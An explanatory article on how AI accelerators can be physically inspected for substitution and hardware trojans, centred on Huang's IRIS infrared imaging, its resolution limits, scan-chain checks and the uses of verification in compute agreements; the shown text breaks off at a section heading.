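# Physical inspection of AI chips: infrared imaging, cameras and tamper evidence

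## What a chip inspection has to establish

Physical inspection of a chip means examining it by eye, camera, microscope or X-ray to find out what circuit it contains and whether anyone has altered it. Electronics companies inspect chips to catch counterfeits, and security researchers look for deliberately hidden circuitry. More recently, people working on AI governance have become interested in inspection. Frontier AI models run on thousands of AI accelerators, processors (usually GPUs) built to train and run such models. Any agreement about who holds these chips or what they do with them would need a way to check the hardware.

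Most buyers check only the label, which can prove little, as hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang learned in December 2009. A factory making the chumby One, a small consumer device, had reported a sharp drop in the share of working units. Huang traced the failures to one lot of Kingston microSD memory cards, as he recounts in *On MicroSD Problems*, a post on his blog, bunniestudios. Every card in the lot had the same lot code, whereas the code on normal cards changed with every tray of 96. The electronic identity data on a card from the bad lot had no date and showed a serial number of 2,400, compared with about 2.6 billion on a normal card. Kingston insisted that the cards were authentic and exchanged them, but never explained the numbers.

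Huang then bought more cards, many of them in Shenzhen's electronics markets, and dissolved the packages of seven in nitric acid. Two Kingston cards from the same authorised distributor had different controllers (the chip that manages the memory) and different internal construction. The irregular one had the same controller as a card that a market stall was putting into Kingston packaging. A Samsung card with a blank face was among the best built of the cards.

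The survey included a SanDisk card, a Samsung card and one with no Kingston mark, although *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes all the cards as if they had been advertised as the same Kingston 2GB product. Huang's conclusion that "labels can't be trusted" still holds, because the Kingston cards differed from one another. Such differences don't prove fraud, however. According to bunniestudios' *On Hacking MicroSD Cards*, even the largest vendors reserve the right to pair different memory chips and controllers under one part number. An inspector who opens two such cards and finds different circuits still has to know which differences the maker intended.

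### The parts of a chip

The working part of a chip is the die, a single piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Its transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, lie in a thin layer at one face. The manufacturer builds layers of metal wiring on top of them. The lowest, called the first metal layer or M1, connects directly to the transistors and helps join them into standard cells. These are ready-made blocks, such as logic gates or one-bit stores, that engineers assemble into digital circuits. Higher layers carry signals between cells. The topmost metal often forms a regular grid that distributes power and hides the logic beneath it from an ordinary microscope.

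Designers call the wired face of the die the front side and the bare silicon face the back side. Many modern products use flip-chip packages, in which the front side faces down towards the circuit board and solder connections carry power and signals between the die and the board. Someone looking at the finished board sees only the back side, a plain silvery rectangle that is sometimes painted. Other packages enclose the die completely in black plastic. Visible light can't reach the circuit in either kind of package, but infrared light can pass through bare silicon, and Huang's inspection method relies on this.

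### From design to use

A chip begins as a written description of what the circuit should do. Software turns the description into a list of cells and connections, and then into a layout, which is a drawing of every shape on every layer. A dishonest designer can put a backdoor into the description, and every later step will reproduce it.

The factory transfers the layout to the silicon through masks, which work like stencils. Huang, who has edited masks himself, writes in bunniestudios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* that chips are "surprisingly malleable" even after the design is finished. An edit at this stage can create a hardware trojan, a deliberate hidden change that adds or weakens a function. Some proposed trojans alter only the doping, the trace impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. Huang's 2023 paper describes these as invisible to most forms of inspection. Factories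 can also produce bad chips without any change to the circuit. Huang suspected that his microSD cards came from a "ghost shift", in which a worker runs the production line off the books, often with material that should have been scrapped. The markings on such goods look authentic because the goods come from the same line as the genuine product.

Relabelling and substitution become possible at packaging, which gives the die its outward identity. Factories still authenticate components mostly by how the package looks, including the font of the laser-etched numbers, the position of the mark for the first pin and the texture of the plastic. bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* adds that many chips also hold an electronic serial number, but that buyers usually have no easy way to authenticate it with the maker. At board assembly, someone can fit a different chip from the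 one in the plans or add an extra one. In Dark Reading's *Evidence-Based Trust Gets Black Hat Europe Spotlight* (2020), Huang said he wanted to be able to confirm "that there are no extra parts in a motherboard".

Couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers then handle the product as it travels, and a customer can buy a device, tamper with it and return it to the seller in its original box. Each stop is an opportunity to insert malicious hardware, according to the abstract of *IRIS*, Huang's December 2024 talk at 38C3, that year's edition of a large hacker congress in Germany. After delivery, the owner has the machine to himself and can tamper with it too.

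In two US cases, prosecutors allege simple deceptions with AI hardware that did not require altering the chips themselves. The US Department of Justice describes a complaint alleging that warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels on GPUs with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", before export. In a separate case, reported by Fortune (2026), prosecutors allege that smugglers used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers after the real servers, made by Supermicro, had gone to China. The smugglers then allegedly used the dummies to fool a US Department of Commerce audit.

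### Four questions

These failures call for different evidence, so it helps to ask separately whether the chip is the right part, whether it was built as designed, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether the design itself is trustworthy.

The first question is about identity, and the inspector can answer it by comparing the chip with a genuine specimen of the same product. The dummy servers would fail this test as soon as someone opened the case. Whether a chip was built as designed is harder to settle, because the inspector needs the design files or a picture of a chip already shown to match them. A perfect match with another chip of the same model does not rule out a swap, so to find out whether a chip has changed, the inspector needs an earlier record of that individual chip, such as a factory photograph or an intact seal.

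A reference image is a picture or design file of a chip assumed to be correct, which an inspector compares with another chip. The right kind of reference can help answer the first three questions, but it can't answer the fourth, because comparison only finds differences. If the designer put a backdoor into every copy, every copy will match. In *IRIS*, the slides of his 2024 talk, bunnie explicitly assumed that the supply chain contains two versions of the chip, one with the modification and one without. He set aside chips that are "bad by design" as a different question.

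A poor choice of reference can weaken even the second answer. If the inspector takes the reference image from a chip in the same tainted batch, a match shows only that the batch is uniform. Huang hopes owners of better microscopes will publish images for everyone else to use. This would help expose odd batches, but inspectors would then have to trust whoever made the images.

Publishing the design helps with the fourth question because outsiders can then read it, but it doesn't answer the second. Huang calls open source "necessary but not sufficient" for trusting a phone, in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation of how hardware implants and supply chain hacks* (2019). Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review. If the designer is untrusted,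 they write, a checker must show both that the hardware matches its claimed design and that the claimed design is free of backdoors. Checking for backdoors requires people to read and test the design, which a camera cannot do.

### Time of check and time of use

A user can check a copy of a program with its hash, a short string computed from the file. Changing even one digit of the file produces a very different string. Experts can therefore review a program once and publish its hash, and a user can confirm, just before running it, that his copy is the one they reviewed. Hardware has no comparable check. To see individual transistors with an electron microscope, an analyst must strip away the layers above them, which destroys the chip, so a chip in use can never be one that was inspected this way.

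An inspection cannot detect changes made to a chip afterward, a problem security engineers call the gap between time of check and time of use (TOCTOU). Huang (2020), in *Trustable Hardware as a TOCTOU Problem*, observed that hardware is usually verified far from where it is used, and under different management. Even a test that does not damage the chip leaves this gap if the chip must travel to a distant laboratory and back by courier.

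An inspector can shorten the interval between inspection and use by examining the chip in place shortly before it is used, which is the appeal of infrared imaging on the circuit board. Seals and cameras instead make interference during that interval visible. The inspector can also destroy a random sample of chips and draw conclusions about the rest. Baker and colleagues consider this for AI chips, but a modern chip can have up to 100 layers to remove and scan, and they expect that doing it quickly would be expensive. Sampling also requires that the inspector, not the owner, choose which chips to cut open. An AI accelerator stays in service for years, so a single check on delivery leaves nearly all of its working life uncovered.

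### How hard a change is to find

Huang's 2024 talk sorted changes into four threat levels, according to the price of the tools needed to detect them.

| Level | Detection tools | Kind of change | Example | Who checks today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under $1,000 | Misrepresented goods | One product sold as another | Routine |
| 1 | $1,000–10,000 | An added or altered block of circuitry | A network chip that secretly records traffic | Some targeted industries |
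| 2 | $10,000–100,000 | A small change to the logic inside a block | A processor that skips a memory-protection check | Mostly academic papers |
| 3 | Over $1 million, or new techniques | An edit to the masks that adds no logic gates | A cipher that does less scrambling than it should | Possibly only destructive analysis would find it |

The bands are one engineer's rough estimates of how much inspection costs, which can be very different from how much tampering costs. For the network chip, Huang put the attacker's initial cost below $300,000. The processor change might take only ten to a hundred extra logic cells among the millions or billions on a die. In the cipher example, a change to the vertical connections between wiring layers might be enough. The altered chip would still encrypt and decrypt correctly, with much the same timing and power consumption, so ordinary use would not reveal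 the change.

According to Huang, hardly anyone looks beyond Level 0, and the public companies that do don't disclose what they find because it would hurt their business. If he is right, the scarcity of reported trojans is only weak evidence that they are rare, though it doesn't suggest that they are common.

### When the owner is the suspect

Huang wrote for users who want to know whether somebody else has interfered with their hardware. A compute commitment is a promise about AI computing hardware, such as how many chips exist, where they are or what they run. Under such a commitment, the party with the hardware is the one whose compliance is in question. Baker and colleagues call this party the Prover and the party checking it the Verifier. The Prover, which may be a company or a government, declares its large computing clusters and what it uses them for, and the Verifier tries to establish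 that the declarations are accurate and complete.

Here the person holding the chip has a motive to deceive, and the time and privacy to do it. Baker and colleagues also consider a case where designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude under government direction. Such a government could afford Level 3.

How much this matters depends on the promise. For a limit on the number of accelerators, the first question matters most: whether the objects in the racks are the declared parts and not dummies or something more powerful. Even then, a dishonest designer could understate a chip's performance, so the Verifier would have to compare the chip with known ones or measure its performance. A promise about what the chips run requires more from the inspection if the proof comes from security features inside those chips, because all four questions then apply.

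Such features usually work by attestation. The chip holds a secret cryptographic key, measures the software it has loaded and signs a message reporting the result. The Verifier checks the signature. This is quick, works at a distance and shows which software is running, which no photograph can do. But the signature proves only that something with access to the key produced the message. Altered hardware can forge the measurements. Huang makes the same objection to a chip's built-in tests, since a modified circuit can include extra logic that gives the right answers during a test.

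Such security features have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type, and note that hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. Inspection provides evidence without relying on the chip's own circuits to report it, and could support attestation by showing that the part that holds the key and signs messages matches its design.

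Inspecting a chip would not show who else has its key. One problem for verifiable supply chains listed in *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, a post from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, is whether inspection can reveal if the keys embedded in a chip are trustworthy. A factory that kept a copy of the key would leave no mark on the die. Baker and colleagues look to key management for a remedy, with new keys generated securely and a way to revoke the old ones.

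## Infrared imaging through the back of a chip

IRIS, short for Infra-Red, In Situ, is Huang's method for photographing the circuit of a chip that is already on its board. The inspector shines infrared light on the back of the die and records the reflection with a digital camera whose infrared-blocking filter has been removed. This doesn't damage the chip or require taking it out of the product. Huang published the idea in March 2023 and has since built an automatic microscope for it. The images clearly show processor cores and blocks of memory, but they show individual logic gates only on chips made with old manufacturing processes. The method's value therefore depends on how much an attacker could do with changes too small to appear in the images.

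### Why silicon lets infrared light through

Silicon absorbs a photon, a single packet of light, when the photon has enough energy to free an electron. Visible light, which for most people ends at a deep red of about 700 nanometres (nm), has more than enough energy, so a bare die looks like dark metal. Photons of longer wavelengths have less energy, and between about 1000 and 1100 nm they fall below the threshold. Huang writes that silicon is as transparent as a pane of glass above 1100 nm.

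Ordinary camera sensors are also made of silicon and detect light by absorbing it, so they are least sensitive to the wavelengths that pass most easily through a chip. IRIS uses the narrow band of wavelengths that silicon partly transmits and partly absorbs. Huang estimates that at 1000 nm, a sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity and 0.3 mm of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light. Together, these losses make the signal about 100 times weaker than in visible light. A brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds can make up for that.

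The figure is rough. It covers only one trip through the silicon, but light that reflects off the circuit makes two, and at 1000 nm the second would dim it by another factor of ten. However, Huang uses lamps of 1050 to 1070 nm, where silicon is more transparent. He also switched to a surveillance-camera sensor, which has close to 40% of its peak response at 1000 nm, according to bunniestudios' *Designing The Light Source for IRIS*.

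Lamps outside that range work less well. Huang found that LEDs with shorter wavelengths are cheaper, but that their glare off the chip's outer surface hides the reflection from the wiring. Beyond 1100 nm, the camera records so little light that the image is faint and noisy.

Inside the die, the light passes the transistors and reflects mostly off the first metal layer. Areas with a lot of metal look bright, and areas packed with transistors look dark. The pattern of that layer roughly shows where the standard cells are, but the image shows little of the wiring above it, so two chips with the same cells and different wiring can look alike.

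### The diffraction limit

Light spreads slightly as it passes through a lens, and the spreading sets a limit on detail that no camera can remove. The usual formula is

d = λ / (2 × NA)

where d is the smallest spacing at which two lines still look separate and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For a wavelength of 1050 nm and a lens with an NA of 0.5, d = 1050 / (2 × 0.5) = 1050 nm, or about one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre).

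A common type of standard cell in a 28 nm process is about 0.8 microns tall, so rows of these cells are too close together for this lens to separate. A lens with a higher NA would resolve finer detail, but in air the NA cannot exceed 1, which limits d to about half a micron. A shorter wavelength would also help, but silicon becomes opaque as the wavelength gets shorter. Lenses that press directly against the silicon can do better, as can some laser microscopes, but they cost much more.

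Extra magnification doesn't overcome the limit either. Huang's automatic machine records about 4.75 pixels per micron, which bunniestudios' *Archive for the ‘IRIS’ Category* (2024) calls its "effective resolution". Each pixel therefore covers about 0.2 microns, but the machine can't resolve details that small because the blur spreads across neighbouring pixels. The post also estimates that the lens has a depth of field of about 8.5 microns. By a common rule of thumb (depth of field is roughly λ divided by NA squared), this implies an NA of about 0.35 and a resolution limit nearer 1.5 microns.

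A logic gate too small to make out still affects the image because it scatters light in its own way, so the brightness of a region gives a clue to the kinds of gates in it. The brightness also changes with the direction of the light. Huang compares looking at a chip to looking at a hologram, and found that he learned more about the types of cell by moving the lamp around the chip. However, different arrangements of gates might produce the same brightness.

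### The microscope and the procedure

The idea came from research papers on extracting secret keys from chips. The experiments used scanning-laser machines from the Japanese company Hamamatsu that cost roughly a million dollars. Huang bought old lasers and a scrapped microscope, hoping to build a cheap copy. He dropped the laser plan after he came across Flickr photographs by Fritzchens Fritz, who was taking pictures through the backs of chips with a Sony camera and an infrared lamp.

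The simplest version of IRIS uses a $180 inspection camera. Removing its infrared filter takes a few minutes, though on other cameras this can be very complicated. The user adds a pair of infrared LEDs, then adjusts the lighting and focus by hand until the circuit appears. In his 2024 talk, bunnie said a manual set-up cost under €300. He described it as fussy and hard to repeat, but good enough for an owner who inspects only newly bought chips. He later admitted on bunniestudios that he had picked every sharp image in the 2023 paper from dozens of fuzzy ones.

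An automatic version costs about €5,000. The operator marks three corners of the chip, and the machine scans it. Jubilee, an open-source motion platform, moves the microscope in steps of about 10 microns. That is too coarse for a lens with an 8.5-micron depth of focus, so Huang built a finer stage to hold the chip. The stage rests on three voltage-controlled actuators that change height by up to 100 microns. At each stop, software moves the chip up and down by a few microns, measures the image's sharpness and picks the best height within a couple of seconds. The stage cost a few hundred dollars, including custom metalwork.

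Huang needed three attempts to get the lighting right. He first fixed bars of LEDs beside the chip, but the angle of the light changed as the microscope moved, so he could not compare one part of a chip with another. Lining up a chip took half an hour of prodding with tweezers, and he found the result almost impossible to reproduce. In the current version, two panels of 1050 nm and 1200 nm LEDs travel with the lens, and motors swing them around the chip and tilt them while keeping them aimed at the point in focus. Repeatable lighting is important for verification because a change of angle can make two identical chips look different.

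Good microscopes have lens coatings that reduce stray reflections of visible light but also dim infrared. A cheap uncoated microscope from a Shenzhen market worked better than coated models. For the final machine, Huang bought an objective made for infrared.

Each photograph covers a strip of silicon only 0.8 mm wide. A chip of a couple of dozen square millimetres needs a few hundred overlapping photographs, according to bunniestudios' *Archive for the ‘IRIS’ Category* (2026). The machine's positioning is off by tens of microns, so software has to align the photographs by their content. Panorama software does this badly on chips because it looks for distinctive features, and a chip is full of repeating patterns. Huang wrote his own program, which works across the chip row by row and matches a patch of each new photograph against its neighbours above and to the left. A person first approves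 each match along the top and left edges, because a mistake there would spread through the whole picture.

According to Huang's slides, each photograph takes under ten seconds, and joining about 200 of them takes 10 to 15 minutes, with some manual cleanup. Taking 200 photographs therefore needs at most about 33 minutes, so imaging a small chip takes less than an hour in all. The time grows with the area of the die.

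### Which chips it works on

IRIS needs bare silicon facing the camera. Many phone chips qualify, because makers solder the die straight to the board with no package around it. Chips in the larger flip-chip packages common in high-performance computing also qualify. The method doesn't work if a plastic shell, a film or a coat of paint covers the silicon.

The finish on the back of the silicon also affects the image. Manufacturers thin wafers by grinding the backs, which leaves fine ridges that bend the light and cause bright streaks across the image. The angle of the streaks varies from chip to chip. Polarising filters might reduce them, but Huang had trouble finding any that work at these wavelengths. A mirror polish solves the problem, and some flip-chip products already have one because it improves cooling. Huang says polishing other chips is neither difficult nor unusual, but factories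 do it only on request.

The third condition is that the wafer is lightly doped, as TSMC's are, so that enough infrared light gets through. Heavily doped silicon scatters too much of it. Huang's slides list Intel as using heavily doped silicon, and also list China's SMIC, but with a question mark. In early tests, light from his 1200 nm LEDs got through some of the more difficult chips, but he was not sure he understood why it didn't get through the others.

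Metal on the back of a chip blocks the view completely. Huang told a reader that IRIS cannot work on chips that receive their power through the back, a design the reader said was now standard in high-end processors. For the most advanced chips, he knew of no reliable check except X-ray ptychography, which requires a particle accelerator. He advised storing secret keys in a separate chip instead, made with an older process so that an inspector can photograph it.

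Huang concludes in the slides that the manufacturer must "design for inspectability". An inspector who arrives after the chips are made has to work with whatever package, polish and doping the maker chose.

### The first images, 2023

One of the two chips shown in Huang's 2023 paper was the BCM5976, a touchscreen driver for older iPhones, still soldered to its board. The chip is 3.9 mm wide and the image is 2,330 pixels wide, so each pixel covers about 1.67 microns. Huang could pick out the data converters along the top and right edges, several memory arrays in the lower half, and a large area of standard cells. He did not know the chip's process node, but if it were 28 nm, a logic gate would be half a pixel tall.

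The other was the Armada610, an older processor in a flip-chip package with a polished back, which Huang knew was made on a 55 nm process. The die is 8 mm wide, and the overall image is at 1.86 microns per pixel. A close-up at 1.13 microns per pixel showed the amplifiers that read the memory and single transistors in the input and output circuits, where transistors are much larger than in ordinary logic. The standard cells appeared only as texture.

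Huang concluded from these images that IRIS can count large blocks, such as memories, data converters and contact pads, and can measure medium-sized structures approximately, but cannot resolve single gates. He also predicted that IRIS could determine the size of a memory to within a few rows or columns even on a chip made in a process below 10 nm, though the paper has no image of such a chip.

### Counting gates

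A year later Huang published images from the automatic machine. One chip was made on SkyWater's 130 nm process, whose design rules are public, and contained a processor core that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. Huang laid the design files over the photograph and coloured each cell by type. The cells in the design lined up with spots in the image, and he judged that IRIS had "a reasonable chance" of counting every gate on a chip of this generation.

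Huang compared it with a 22 nm chip, also with a RISC-V core, at the same scale. Nearly the whole core fitted into an area that had held only a small part of the older one, and a single gate could be as small as a few pixels. Huang claimed that IRIS could show that a region of this chip held no more than "a couple dozen extra flip flops", which are circuits that each store one bit.

Huang points out that the comparison is flawed because the 130 nm chip had a mirror polish, while the 22 nm chip had only been ground, which made the newer chip's image worse than it needed to be. The limit of a couple of dozen flip-flops may therefore be too pessimistic. Huang also judged this limit by eye, gave no error rate, and did not report adding flip-flops to a design to see whether he could find them.

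Even an accurate count of a chip's cells could miss tampering. On many chips, wiring takes up so much space that filler cells, which are dummy transistors with no logical function, occupy most of the area. An attacker could replace filler with working logic without making the chip any bigger. A useful count would therefore have to distinguish filler cells from logic cells.

By December 2024 Huang was trying to automate the census. His software lines up the design's map of cells with the photograph, and he wanted a neural network to estimate the number of gates in each area, with a margin of error to account for noise, dirt, scratches and manufacturing variation. The slides describe this as work in progress. His IRIS posts from spring 2026 are about memory and give no results from the census.

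In the same talk he went through his threat levels. A network chip that secretly records traffic, for example, needs a processor core and some memory. To show how conspicuous these would be, he pointed out a small core and a block of 4 to 16 KiB of memory on an image of a real chip, probably from a 65 nm process. He said such additions are easy to find with a reference image.

Huang called a change of ten to a hundred cells inside a processor "probably detectable", because even a small addition to the design can make the software that places the cells rearrange the neighbouring ones. This would disturb the visible pattern over a wider area. But he conceded that a very capable attacker could lock the original cells in place. An attacker might also choose gates that look like the ones they replace, since gates appear only as fuzzy blobs. Such a change would probably leave other traces, such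 as altered power consumption or less margin in the chip's timing, but an image would not show them.

The talk's hardest example was an edit to the wiring alone, and there Huang expected no difference between the images at all.

### A separate build at MIT

Most of what is known about IRIS comes from its inventor. An exception is *Open-IRIS* (Becker, 2025), an MIT undergraduate thesis that describes a different machine, built for under $1,000. Becker tested its resolution on a standard plate marked with lines of known spacing. The machine could separate details of 5.34 microns with a 5× lens and 3.47 microns with a 20× lens.

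The better figure is more than three times coarser than the one-micron limit worked out above, and more than four times the height of a 28 nm standard cell. A low-cost instrument can therefore fall well short of the theoretical limit. Huang's machine may not perform as badly, because its optics are different, but he has not published a comparable test. An inspector who plans to rely on IRIS should measure the resolution of the actual machine.

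Becker's mechanical results were closer to Huang's. The stage returned to the same place within 6.5 microns, but could be 35.5 microns from its intended position. Huang also reports positioning errors of tens of microns and corrects them when he joins the photographs.

### Counting memory on the Baochip-1x

The next demonstration used the Baochip-1x, a 22 nm microcontroller (a small self-contained computer). Much of its design is public. Its package is designed to make infrared inspection easier, according to *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, Crowd Supply's sales page for a board that carries the chip.

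In May 2026 Huang used this chip to ask how much memory a designer could hide. A secure computer often starts by erasing or checking all the memory it knows about, so that no foreign program can survive there, but hidden memory would escape the check. A few extra kilobytes would not change the size of the Baochip-1x, and normal variation between chips would mask their effect on power consumption. The designer could also keep the memory switched off until a program sends a secret sequence, which makes it practically impossible to find by trying addresses. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, from bunniestudios, explains how to look for it in an infrared image instead.

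Designers add SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, in ready-made blocks. Each block is a grid of one-bit cells with supporting circuits around it. The cells are far too small to resolve with infrared light, but the circuits that read the columns are wider, because each serves four columns of cells.

Huang's main example is a memory block that holds 1,024 words of 32 bits. In the image, 16 column circuits lie on each side of a central spine, which gives the 32 bits of a word. The storage appears as eight dark rectangles. Each is 16 × 4 = 64 cells wide, and the design calls for 64 rows. Each rectangle therefore holds 4,096 bits, and the block holds 32,768, which equals 1,024 × 32. Huang could count the column circuits and rectangles in the image, but the rows aren't visible. He infers that there are 64 by matching the visible features against the list of memories in the design.

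The evidence is strongest for whole blocks. Even the smallest are far larger than the finest detail IRIS can resolve, and even a tiny memory block needs its own supporting circuits. Huang says that the most basic home set-up would reveal an extra block, and that the number of blocks on the Baochip-1x matches the source code. Extra columns should also be visible, because they need extra column circuits, but he could "just barely" make out the columns in one densely packed block.

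Huang also worked from images taken with much better equipment than IRIS. According to bunniestudios' *Name that Ware April 2026* (2026), a company called Fail Sec Labs took the detailed images with a Hamamatsu iPhemos-MP, a laser-scanning microscope that Huang calls "very expensive". He says a home-built IRIS shows many of the same details with less clarity and contrast, and he posted full-chip images from two IRIS set-ups for comparison. But his worked examples rely on the laser images, so they don't establish that someone could count columns at 22 nm with a cheap camera.

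#### What could still hide

Extra memory rows are the weak point. The first of two attackers Huang considers can change the design but has to use the factory's approved memory blocks. A block of 1,024 words already uses every address that ten bits allow, so adding even four words requires another level of address circuitry and makes the block noticeably larger, which Huang thinks an inspector would spot.

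The other attacker works inside the factory and can redraw the memory itself. Huang calls detection in this case "a coin toss". He expects to catch an extra row on an older chip and thinks he probably would at 22 nm, but he can't rule out a row small enough to disappear in the noise. One row in the example would hold four 32-bit words, or 128 bits, which is enough for a copy of a common type of encryption key.

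Huang estimates that a few dozen bytes of extra memory could escape detection, compared with several kilobytes without inspection. An attacker would also need to hide the logic that uses the extra row, and factories rarely accept custom memory because it is so hard to make. An inspector could check a suspicious block with laser measurements, or cut open a sample and use an electron microscope. These arguments are sensible, but the estimate comes from one engineer's reading of one chip. So little memory would hardly matter for an agreement that limits the number of AI accelerators, but it could matter a lot in a chip that holds the keys for attestation.

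#### An informal test by an outsider

Huang could refer to the design both when he read the memory blocks and when he matched cells on the 130 nm chip. A blind test, in which someone looks for a planted change without knowing where it is or whether there is one, would be much stronger evidence, but no published IRIS demonstration has been one.

The closest thing to a blind reading is a puzzle on Huang's blog. In April 2026 he posted the laser images of seven memory blocks and asked readers to work out how many bits each held. He named the chip and noted that its source code would narrow down the answers. bunniestudios' *Winner, Name that Ware April 2026* (2026) reports a single entrant, who won the prize by default, and gives the solution. All seven guesses posted with the puzzle were too low, by factors of about 4 to 64.

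One amateur's attempt is weak evidence of what a trained inspector could do, and Huang had not yet published his guide to reading such images. Still, the amateur, who had not matched the image to the design, misread the same kind of image that Huang read correctly. An inspector without the design files could probably count the blocks, but would have much more trouble working out how much each one holds.

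Little public work on IRIS has appeared since then. bunniestudios' *Name that Ware, July 2026* (2026) asked readers to identify another structure inside a chip, and one reader suggested it was a group of large transistors for regulating voltage. The blog's posts from August to October contain no new IRIS results. bunniestudios' *Name that Ware, October 2026* (2026) mentions that Huang posts weekly updates on the Baochip to Discord, so the blog may not reflect all of his work.

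### Why Huang combines images with scan chains

Huang proposes using scan chains, which nearly every chip already contains, to check what a camera misses. A scan chain is extra wiring that links the chip's registers, which each store one bit, into a long line. A tester feeds in a pattern of ones and zeros, lets the logic between the registers act on it, and reads out the result. If the result differs from what the design should produce, something between the registers is wrong. Factories use this test to find manufacturing defects. With enough patterns, a tester can also learn how the gates are connected, which infrared images don't show.

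A scan chain alone is a weak check for deliberate changes, because an attacker can fake the results, as with any other built-in test. The attacker can add a copy of the original logic that produces the output only while the test runs. The tester also can't try every possible pattern, because the number of patterns grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

Images alone give a good idea of how much logic is present but not of how it is wired, so they miss the cipher from Huang's talk that scrambles its data too few times.

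IRIS and scan testing each make the other harder to defeat. Faking a scan test takes extra gates, and IRIS limits how many extra gates a chip can contain. An attacker who changes only the wiring adds nothing for the camera to find, but has no new gates to fake the test with. The weakened cipher should then fail a scan test if the test reaches the altered connection.

Spare gates could weaken this argument. A commenter on Huang's blog pointed out that commercial chips contain many unused gates, which let the maker fix bugs late in production by changing a few layers of wiring. An attacker could use them to build a trojan without adding any gates. Huang replied that other researchers had found a solution, in which designers connect the spare gates to the scan chain so that the test shows whether any have been used. This works only if the designer does it in advance.

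The same commenter suggested drawing the whole circuit two or four times larger than necessary in an old process, so that every legitimate gate is big enough to photograph and anything smaller would look suspicious. Huang liked the idea but noted that an attacker could still put a few tiny gates on the masks. The commenter then suggested filling all unused space in the first metal layer with dummy shapes, so that an attacker would have no room to connect anything. This would make the chip slower, and neither reported trying it.

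#### How large a fake would have to be

The combination works only if the smallest successful fake is larger than the smallest addition IRIS can detect. Designers can make the smallest fake larger. In 2023 Huang suggested a self-test that mixes data from the chip's normal operation with test data to produce a checksum, a short value that depends on all of it. A trojan would have to keep track of the same data to produce the right checksum. Each bit would require a flip-flop and a handful of gates, so the designer could keep adding bits until the trojan became too big to hide. Simpler protections don't make the trojan grow in this way. Logic locking, for example, adds gates that work properly only when they receive a secret key, and an attacker who knows the key can bypass it with just a few gates.

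An attacker might also scatter the extra gates across the chip so that no single area looks wrong. Running the test at high speed makes this harder because signals take time to travel, so the extra gates have to sit close to the circuit they imitate. Huang mentions measuring the delay along individual paths for the same purpose.

How much of this a chip needs depends on its process node. The table gives Huang's expectations from 2024.

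| Process | What IRIS can show | Scan test needed | Size of fake the test must force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | Individual gates | A simple chain may be enough | Not stated |
| 22 nm | No more than a couple of dozen extra flip-flops | Several chains with patterns that can't be predicted from one another | Dozens of gates |
| Most advanced | Less detail than at 22 nm | More chains, plus other design measures | Hundreds of gates |

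These numbers are uncertain. In 2023, Huang estimated from a rough calculation for a 28 nm process that a checksum with just a few bits of data would force a fake to be large enough to see. A year later, after imaging a 22 nm chip, he put the detection limit at a couple of dozen flip-flops. The processes are similar, so the change suggests that the first estimate was optimistic, although the later chip's poor finish may account for some of the difference. He had no images of the most advanced chips.

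The method also requires the chip's maker to publish the test patterns and leave the scan chain open. Makers usually keep the patterns secret and often disable the chain permanently before selling the chip, since anyone who can use it can read out everything the chip holds, including keys. Huang suggests letting the buyer run the test once and then disable the chain. That would suit someone buying a password manager, but inspectors who return to the same chips year after year would get the full check only on the first visit. After that, they would have only the images, which cannot reveal a change in the wiring.

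Huang describes the combined result as "high confidence" but still probabilistic, because neither the images nor the test patterns cover everything. He would like a mathematical proof of how much logic a given test could miss, but says he lacks the training to produce one. He has not reported testing the full combination on a chip with a known trojan.

Huang argues that IRIS is still useful as a deterrent. An attacker might spend tens of millions of dollars on the ability to plant trojans in chips, and currently has little fear of discovery. If inspection equipment costs hundreds or a few thousand dollars and more than a handful of people use it regularly, the attacker may be caught before recovering the investment. This is why Huang chose a cheap camera over a sharper one. The argument is reasonable for products sold to the public, because an attacker can't know which buyers own a microscope.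 But Huang admits that the attacker may target chips that are harder to inspect instead.

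## Laser, X-ray and electron-microscope inspection

An infrared camera can't separate details much less than a micron apart, and the finest wiring in a modern chip is tens of nanometres wide. Chip makers have sharper instruments for failure analysis, which means finding out why a chip is faulty. Laser microscopes image a chip through the back of the die, as IRIS does, and can also read the state of a circuit while the power is on. X-ray and electron microscopes can show single wires and transistors, but they are slow and usually require cutting or thinning the sample first.

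### Solid immersion lenses

An infrared microscope's numerical aperture can't exceed 1 because of the air between the lens and the chip, as the full definition shows:

NA = n × sin θ

where θ is the angle between the axis of the lens and the steepest ray it collects. The refractive index, n, measures how much a material slows light. It is 1 for air and about 3.5 for silicon, so a lens that collected light inside silicon could have an NA of up to 3.5.

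Light reflected by the circuit bends outwards as it passes from the silicon into the air. Rays more than about 17 degrees from the vertical bounce back into the die, so the microscope loses the fine detail they carried.

A solid immersion lens is a small dome of silicon that the operator presses against the back of the die. Light passes from the die into the dome without bending because both are silicon. It doesn't bend at the dome's curved surface either, because it meets that surface at a right angle, so the steep rays reach the microscope. A differently shaped version of the lens lets the microscope collect even more of these rays.

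With an NA of 3.4 and a wavelength of 1060 nm, the formula for the diffraction limit gives d = 1060 / (2 × 3.4), or about 156 nm. *Rapid Mapping of Digital Integrated Circuit Logic Gates via Multi-Spectral Backside Imaging* (Adato, Uyar and colleagues, 2016) puts the best resolution of real systems at 100 to 150 nm. That is too coarse for the wiring. In the 45 nm process the paper examines, lines in the first metal layer can be 65 nm wide and 65 nm apart, and even a simulated lens with an NA of 3.4 could not resolve them.

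These lenses also cover only a small area at a time. A scan with points 10 to 100 nm apart would need between ten billion and a trillion points per square centimetre. At a million points a second, that would take between three hours and twelve days, not counting the time to move the lens.

### Identifying gates by their colour

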